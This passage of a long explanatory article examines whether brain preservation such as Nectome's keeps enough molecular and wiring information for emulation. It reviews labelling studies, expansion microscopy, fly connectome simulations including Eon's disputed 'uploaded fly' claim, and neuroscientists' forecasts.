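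Huebinger and colleagues tested 16 antibodies that worked in formaldehyde-fixed cells. After fixation with 1% glutaraldehyde and 4% formaldehyde, 14 still labelled the right structures. Another antibody, not among the 16, gave a clear signal only with glutaraldehyde. For the two that failed, a different antibody against the same protein might work. But the cells were thin and were fixed for 20 minutes at a third of Nectome's glutaraldehyde concentration.

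Thicker tissue is harder to label. *A Quantitative Study of Inhibitory Interneurons in Laminae I-III* used 0.2% glutaraldehyde to hold GABA in place in mouse spinal cord, but the GABA antibodies barely penetrated the slices, so the researchers examined only cells at the cut surface. Osmium, one of the heavy-metal stains used in electron microscopy, and the epoxy resin also make some proteins harder to label. The proteins that resin affects include membrane receptors, which a simulation particularly needs. Laboratories have developed special protocols to address this, some of which leave out the osmium.

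Storage can make labelling worse. *Fluid preservation in brain banking* reviewed 91 studies of tissue kept in fluid. Most found no significant change, but where there was one, it was most often weaker antibody binding, which researchers commonly attribute to crosslinks that keep forming for years. Cold should slow this down. In *Immunoelectron Microscopic Characterization of Vasopressin-Producing Neurons in the Hypothalamo-Pituitary Axis*, macaque brain tissue stored for up to six years in antifreeze at −25 °C still had readable fine structure and bound antibodies adequately. That temperature is close to Nectome's planned −32 °C, but the researchers had fixed the tissue with formaldehyde alone and added a little glutaraldehyde after storage.

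The number of proteins is a bigger obstacle. According to Song, a synapse contains 1,000 to 2,000 kinds. Wilhelm and colleagues imaged their 62 proteins in separate samples, each alongside two markers for orientation. NIH's *Multiplexed Nanoscale Protein Mapping Through Expansion Microscopy and Immuno-SABER* describes a $2.7 million grant that Boyden's group received in 2020 to image at least 30 proteins, and ideally 50, in one expanded specimen. Each antibody would carry its own DNA tag, so that researchers could image the proteins in successive rounds. Even if the group reached 50, it would image only 2.5% to 5% of the kinds in a synapse.

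### Eight banked brains

McKenzie, Keberle and colleagues (2026), in *Expansion microscopy of banked brain tissue*, tested ExM on cortex from six humans and two dogs, and compared it with EM on some of the same brains. The delay between death and preservation ranged from 40 minutes to 91 hours. Every sample expanded well, by 15 to 17.7 times, and had visible synapses.

The tissue also contained dark, empty-looking patches, which grew larger and more common with longer delays. EM mainly shows lipids, so McKenzie and colleagues had hoped that ExM would reveal surviving proteins in some of these patches. But the patches looked much the same under both methods, which suggests that the damage was real.

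They then picked 50 synapses in each set of images from one 78-year-old donor, preserved 4.25 hours after death, and tried to follow the two neurons at each synapse.

| | ExM | EM |
|---|---|---|
| Branches traced | 100 | 100 |
| Followed through the whole stack | 1 | 6 |
| Average distance followed | 0.89 µm | 1.10 µm |
| Depth of the stack | 5.98 µm | 5.16 µm |

The difference between 1 and 6 could easily be due to chance, because there was only one donor and so few successes. Both results are very poor for anyone hoping to recover the wiring.

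Antibodies against two synapse-related proteins worked at fourfold expansion, but both signals faded badly at sixteenfold, where the molecules lie much further apart. The team restored the signal for one target, a group of adhesion proteins called γ-protocadherins, by adding layers of antibody over four rounds.

Each neuron makes its own random selection of protocadherin variants and keeps it over time, so these proteins could serve as natural barcodes, like E11 Bio's, for matching pieces of a neuron across a damaged stretch of a preserved brain. But the antibody in this experiment recognised all the γ variants at once, so it couldn't distinguish one neuron from another. Nobody yet knows whether each stretch of a branch contains enough copies of the proteins to read.

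The experiment doesn't test ASC, because these brains went into formaldehyde, most of them hours after death. It does show that a synapse can be easy to find and label in tissue where almost nobody could trace which neurons it joins. Four of the authors work or worked for Sparks Brain Preservation, a non-profit in the same field as Nectome, and three work for the company that supplied the expansion kit.

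### Inferring molecules from shape

Someone reading out a preserved brain may not have to label every molecule, because some of a neuron's chemistry can be inferred from its shape. Song's example was the pyramidal cell, a common type in the cortex and hippocampus that always uses glutamate. If a synapse can be traced back to a pyramidal cell, its vesicles must contain glutamate. Fixation provides another clue. Song said that vesicles at both excitatory and inhibitory synapses are round in life, but aldehydes turn the ones holding GABA into ellipsoids.

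Software now also predicts transmitters from EM images. It can combine its predictions across a neuron's synapses, because a neuron generally releases the same transmitter or transmitters at all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a program could tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote over 25 synapses would then be wrong for fewer than one neuron in a thousand. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the program could misclassify every synapse of a neuron whose synapses look unusual.

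An EM image also contains some information about protein amounts, because Wilhelm and colleagues found that the amounts of some proteins rise in proportion to the size of the synapse, while others vary nonlinearly with it. Shape is a weaker guide to anything that varies between cells of the same type. Knowing that a neuron releases glutamate isn't enough to determine how many receptors are on the other side of the synapse, and learning may have changed that number.

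### Would the detectable molecules be enough?

In 2018 the MIT Media Lab objected that nobody can say whether any method keeps enough of a brain's biomolecules to preserve memories, because nobody knows which ones are needed. It said the question could be settled by measuring enough kinds of molecule throughout a neural circuit, then showing that a simulation built from those measurements does what the circuit did. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review favourable to the idea, concedes that it "has never been proven".

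Song answered this kind of objection in her 2018 talk, though she was not replying to MIT. She said it would "really sink ASC" if the brain stored memories in a form so fragile that rapid fixation, and perhaps also cooling to 10 °C, destroyed it. She found it hard to think of anything in the brain that fits that description.

This is a good reply to the vague worry that something important might be missing, because the missing thing would have to meet a demanding description. It also means nobody has to identify every relevant molecule in advance, as long as fixation keeps nearly all of them. But failing to think of a counterexample is weak evidence when so much about memory is unknown. Fixation changes proteins, so a memory that depended on exactly how certain proteins fold could be lost even if they all stayed in place. Her argument also covers only preservation, and a simulation can't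 use a preserved molecule until someone has a way to detect it.

In 2026 Song added evidence from people whose brain activity had stopped. In 1999 Anna Bågenholm, a Swedish radiologist, became trapped under ice while skiing. Her body cooled to 13.7 °C and, by Song's account, her heart didn't beat for two and a half hours. She recovered almost completely, but had some nerve damage in her hands and feet and lost some very recent memories.

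Surgeons deliberately produce a similar state when they need to stop a patient's circulation. In the deepest version, they cool the body to between 14 and 20 °C. Brain activity then drops below what an electroencephalogram (EEG) can detect from the scalp. Song cites a 2001 study by Stecker and colleagues in which stimulating the wrists of cooled patients with a current 10 to 50 times larger than a normal nerve signal produced no response in the cortex. Of 109 patients examined soon after surgery, 75% were aware, oriented and neurologically normal, though several had suffered strokes before or during it. She also cites Percy and colleagues, who in 2009 interviewed patients in mentally demanding jobs and their relatives, and found that the patients' abilities had held up very well.

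The patients are strong evidence that long-term memory doesn't need continuous brain activity. Their cases also make it unlikely that memories are stored in the short-lived chemical gradients that fixation doesn't preserve. However, a flat EEG doesn't prove that every neuron has stopped, as Song acknowledges, and interviews can miss small memory losses.

Patients' recoveries after cooling are much weaker evidence about fixation, because the brain's molecules can work again after cooling. When a patient warms up, the neurons start firing without anyone having to know what each receptor does or how strong each synapse is. A glutaraldehyde-fixed brain can't restart, so anyone reading it out would have to detect or infer those properties.

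Song proposed a more direct test in 2018. Researchers would train five mice to fear something, leave five untrained, preserve all ten brains, and ask someone to sort them into the two groups from the preserved tissue alone. A random split into two groups of five would have a 1 in 126 chance of being right. Success would show that a trace of the fear memory had survived fixation and that someone could detect it, even if they didn't know how to decode it.

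## Turning the map into a working emulation

An emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain that is accurate enough to do what that brain did. To build one, researchers have to choose equations for the neurons and synapses and find numbers to put into them. They also have to connect the simulated brain to senses and a body, because what an animal perceives depends on how it has just moved. Then they have to compare the result with the original. Most knowledge of these steps comes from fruit flies, because researchers have complete maps of the fly's nervous system and can check a simulation against living flies.

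### The 2024 fly model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are about the simplest kind that still behaves like a neuron. Each has a voltage *v* that moves up or down with its synaptic input *g* and otherwise leaks back to a resting level of −52 millivolts:

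d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* + 52)) / 20 ms

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / 5 ms

If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. After 1.8 milliseconds, *g* jumps in every neuron that the firing neuron connects to, by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between them. The jump is positive if software has predicted an excitatory transmitter and negative if it has predicted an inhibitory one. With these numbers, a resting neuron fires only if spikes arrive at about 160 of its excitatory synapses at once, or at fewer synapses repeatedly.

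Every neuron in the model has the same properties. The 0.275 is the only free parameter, and Shiu and colleagues took the other values from earlier work on flies. They left out neuron shape, gap junctions and long-range chemical signals. No neuron in the model fires without input.

The simulation worked surprisingly well. When the researchers made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths, activity reached MN9 in only one of 100 runs, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

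Of 164 predictions, 91% agreed with experiments. Most of the predictions came from a single screen, in which the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched whether the feeding tube moved.

| | It moved | It didn't move |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

That is 95% correct, but only 14 of the 106 types had any effect, so answering "no" every time would have scored 87%. More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were right. Outside the screen, accuracy was 84%.

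Most of the predictions concern whether switching on a type of neuron makes the feeding tube move. The rest concern matters such as which neurons respond to a stimulus, or which are needed for a behaviour, in two well-studied circuits for feeding and for grooming the antennae. Shiu and colleagues didn't expect the firing rates themselves to be accurate. So a score of 91% doesn't mean the model does 91% of what a fly does.

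Some of the misses have likely explanations. One cell type, Phantom, probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which has no effect in the model because that neuron is already silent. Another, Usnea, seems to rely on neuropeptides, small signalling proteins that the model doesn't include.

### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a startup that Song helped found and now advises, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom itself and eating, next to a flickering display of its simulated brain. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

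The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. Shiu, who now works there, and his colleagues connected the 2024 brain model to NeuroMechFly, a published virtual body with 87 joints. Taste or "virtual dust" activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and software then reads a handful of the fly's more than a thousand descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. The software turns their activity into simple commands such as "forward" or "turn", and controllers trained to imitate real flies convert these into leg movements. The team set by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. It also simulated the visual system, but called that activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influenced what the fly did.

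Critics objected that the brain model contributed very little to the simulated fly's behaviour. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post on LessWrong, points out that in a real fly about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and Eon simulated none of them. A short script telling the body to groom if dusty, feed if it tastes sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies, a brain-emulation organisation, called it a "puppet effect". Hayworth, who had judged Song's prize-winning brains, was also a private adviser to Eon. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, he had told the company not to say it had uploaded a fly without very good evidence.

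Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. They connected a simulation of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained a network to translate between the two. The fly walked, even though the simulated nervous system was a worm's. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, but Eon describes using imitation learning and hand-chosen settings. Either way, realistic walking is poor evidence for a brain model if the body or the training can produce it.

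Song replied to the criticism in the comments under *Less Dead*. She called the fly a "partial upload" and agreed that it wasn't a full one. She said the simulated brain controls the body much as a person controls a video game character. She thought Hayworth was a little harsh to judge a one-line post as if it were a scientific paper, though he is among the scientists she respects most. She was impressed that such simple neurons produced anything like a fly's behaviour, and took this as weak evidence that brains will be fairly easy to simulate from the geometry of their wiring.

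"Weak evidence" seems right, but that evidence comes from the 2024 paper, where shuffling the connections broke the model. The video adds little, because the body could already walk and groom. "Partial upload" is also a very loose term. According to the LessWrong post, it would cover any model that uses real wiring, including the 2024 model before Eon gave it a body.

### Better tests of the wiring

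Several groups have since studied what the wiring itself contributes, using maps that include the nerve cord. The most thorough test of a whole nervous system is by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They applied the settings of the 2024 model to 172,433 neurons without any training. Odours and looming objects drove the sensory neurons, and a fixed rule turned the firing of the leg motor neurons into steps and turns.

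Twenty simulated flies then searched nine arenas containing 32 sources of odour.

| Simulation | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 95% |
| Rewired, with each neuron keeping its number and sign of connections | 18% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| Same leg commands replayed with the senses off | 2% |

This is much better evidence than Eon's video, because the same body did badly when the wiring was wrong. But a rule still produced the stepping. Before giving the model a body, Minnick and colleagues tested 15 pathways whose roles are known from living flies, and only seven passed outright. The escape pathway failed at its last step, where a real fly has a gap junction, but worked once the researchers added a connection by hand.

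Smells caused a subtler problem. In a living fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells, neurons important for learning about smells. In the model it activated 68%, and two different odours produced nearly the same pattern. The team reduced the activity to a realistic level by cutting the output of one class of neuron to 15% of what the map implied. They knew what level to aim for because other researchers had recorded from living flies. Without such recordings, someone working from a preserved human brain might not notice the mistake.

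In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at the leg circuits alone. Many randomly rewired versions produced a rhythm at least as strong as the real wiring did, but the real wiring was better at making opposing muscles take turns. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, it scored 0.31 in one fly, against at most 0.15 for 40 rewired networks, and 0.17 in another fly, against at most 0.08. A walking rhythm in a simulation is therefore not good evidence that the wiring is right. *The cyborg fly* (2026) swapped the parts that move the simulated body and found that reflexes survived, but coordinated movement needed stand-ins that the wiring "could command but not replace".

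Less rigorous experiments have spread much faster. After Janelia and Google released a map of a male fly's nervous system in September 2026, people posted videos of it playing Doom and Beat Saber, a game in which the player slices blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026) reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the maker of the Beat Saber demo had overtrained it on one track, and that it couldn't play others and hardly used its visual input.

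### Why a preserved brain is harder

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows the limits of a wiring map. It has only 302 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in the 1980s, yet nobody can reliably predict its activity from that wiring. When researchers measured how signals spread through living worms, the results differed from predictions based on their anatomy. Shiu and colleagues think this is partly because neurons also signal to one another outside their synapses. Song said in 2018 that simulating the worm would take both the map and a systematic study of how its neurons behave electrically.

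With a living animal, researchers can fill such gaps by fitting a model to recordings or to a task. One group took the wiring of the fly's visual motion system and trained 734 unknown parameters until the network could detect movement. Its neurons then behaved much like those recorded in real flies. The MICrONS researchers trained an artificial network on the recorded responses of mouse neurons to videos, and it could predict their responses to new videos. This network didn't need the wiring map.

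Nectome would have the opposite problem, because someone could map a preserved brain but could never show it a video. The people simulating it would have to measure how each type of neuron behaves in other, living brains, then apply those values to the preserved one. This could work well for properties that all neurons of a type share. It works less well for properties that learning has changed, which are the ones a client would want to keep, and those would have to come from the preserved tissue.

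Flies may therefore make the problem look easier than it is. As Mineault notes, flies' brains are wired very much alike, whereas learning shapes much more of what the mammalian cortex does. A model can reproduce how flies in general find food without containing anything that a particular fly learned. Minnick and colleagues taught their simulated fly to avoid an odour by weakening certain synapses when the smell came with a simulated dopamine signal. But the simulation acquired that memory during the experiment, not from the fly whose brain was mapped.

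Samuel Gershman, a computational neuroscientist at Harvard, made a broader objection in Live Science's *You Should Be Very Skeptical of Nectome's Deadly 'Mind-Uploading Service'*. He agreed that memory depends on the connectome but thought it "almost certainly" impossible to reconstruct all memories from the connections alone. His objection is stronger against relying on a wiring map than against preserving the brain, because a fixed brain also keeps most of its proteins.

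It is also unclear how anyone would check the finished emulation. Researchers can compare individual neurons in a fly, but for a preserved person they would have only records made during life and the memories of people who knew the person. The best evidence might be the emulation recalling something private that someone could confirm and that wasn't in any material used to build it.

### Ten mice and a memory

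Song's 2018 proposal to sort ten preserved mouse brains, five of them from mice trained to fear something, would avoid simulation. A random guess would split the brains into the correct two groups 1 time in 126, or 1 time in 252 if the guesser also had to say which group was trained.

Song suggested labelling the neurons involved in the memory and following their connections into the amygdala, a region important for fear. Software could do the sorting, and running the test on brains preserved in different ways would show which method kept more of the trace. She also imagined storing 100 bits in a mouse and reading them back, a far harder test because the chance of guessing them all correctly would be about one in 10³⁰.

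A 2021 experiment by Goto and colleagues, cited in a reply in the comments under *Less Dead*, gives some reason to expect a visible trace, since they erased memories in mice by stopping synapses from changing size. However, if only the trained mice received electric shocks, the sorter might detect the effects of stress instead of a memory. A better test would give all ten mice the same sounds and shocks, but pair the two for only five of them. Labels that researchers add to a living mouse would also make the task easier than it would be with a human client, who has none.

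Even a correct sort would be a long way from running a mind. Aspirational Neuroscience, a group that promotes research on reading memories from brain structure, set up a $100,000 prize for the more demanding task of decoding a non-trivial memory from a static map of synapses. A commenter under *Less Dead* proposed a test that would also include simulation. Researchers would teach a living fly one of the most sophisticated things a fly can learn, scan its brain and see whether the emulation did it too. Ready-made walking controllers couldn't pass this test, because the behaviour would have to come from what that fly had learned.

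### How long it might take

When asked in 2026 whether Nectome would survive as a business, Song predicted "very impressive uploading results" within the next decade, which she expects to make preservation much more popular. She argued that if the uploads began with aldehyde-fixed brains, they would also prove that fixation keeps the necessary information. They would prove this for the animals uploaded, but a fly upload would be weak evidence that the information survives in a human brain that Nectome reached twelve minutes after death.

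Hayworth is much less optimistic, although he also hopes for uploading in the end. In his response to the Eon video, he wrote that a true fly upload is probably years to decades away and a human one many decades, "perhaps centuries". He thinks the field most lacks a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves.

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie asked 312 neuroscientists about this in a survey published in 2025. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through connections and synaptic strengths. The median estimate was about a 40% chance that someone could in principle extract a long-term memory from a static snapshot of a brain's structure, and about the same chance that a preserved brain would be enough to build an emulation. The median dates for the first successful emulations were around 2045 for the roundworm, 2065 for the mouse and 2125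 for a human. Song didn't say which animal she had in mind, so a good result in a worm or fly could confirm her prediction even if the survey is right about people. But the median neuroscientist expected even the worm to take longer than the decade she predicted.

The field is also very small. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including related work. Shiu is one of the report's five authors. More money or a few new laboratories could therefore change the pace considerably, so any forecast is uncertain.

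### Would it be conscious?

Andregg told a reporter that he and his collaborators think Eon's fly is "conscious in a limited sense". Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious, but neither of them has a test that could settle the question.

In her 2018 talk, Song argued that the brain is a physical thing and that physics is computable, so the brain must be computable too. She said anyone who disagrees should explain what about human behaviour neuroscience, physics and computation can't account for. If she is right, a good enough simulation would behave as the person did, but someone could accept this and still not know whether the simulation felt anything.

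When the MIT Media Lab ended its work with Nectome in 2018, its second objection was that nobody can directly measure consciousness, so nobody knows how to determine what a simulation would "feel" like, even one the size of a human brain.
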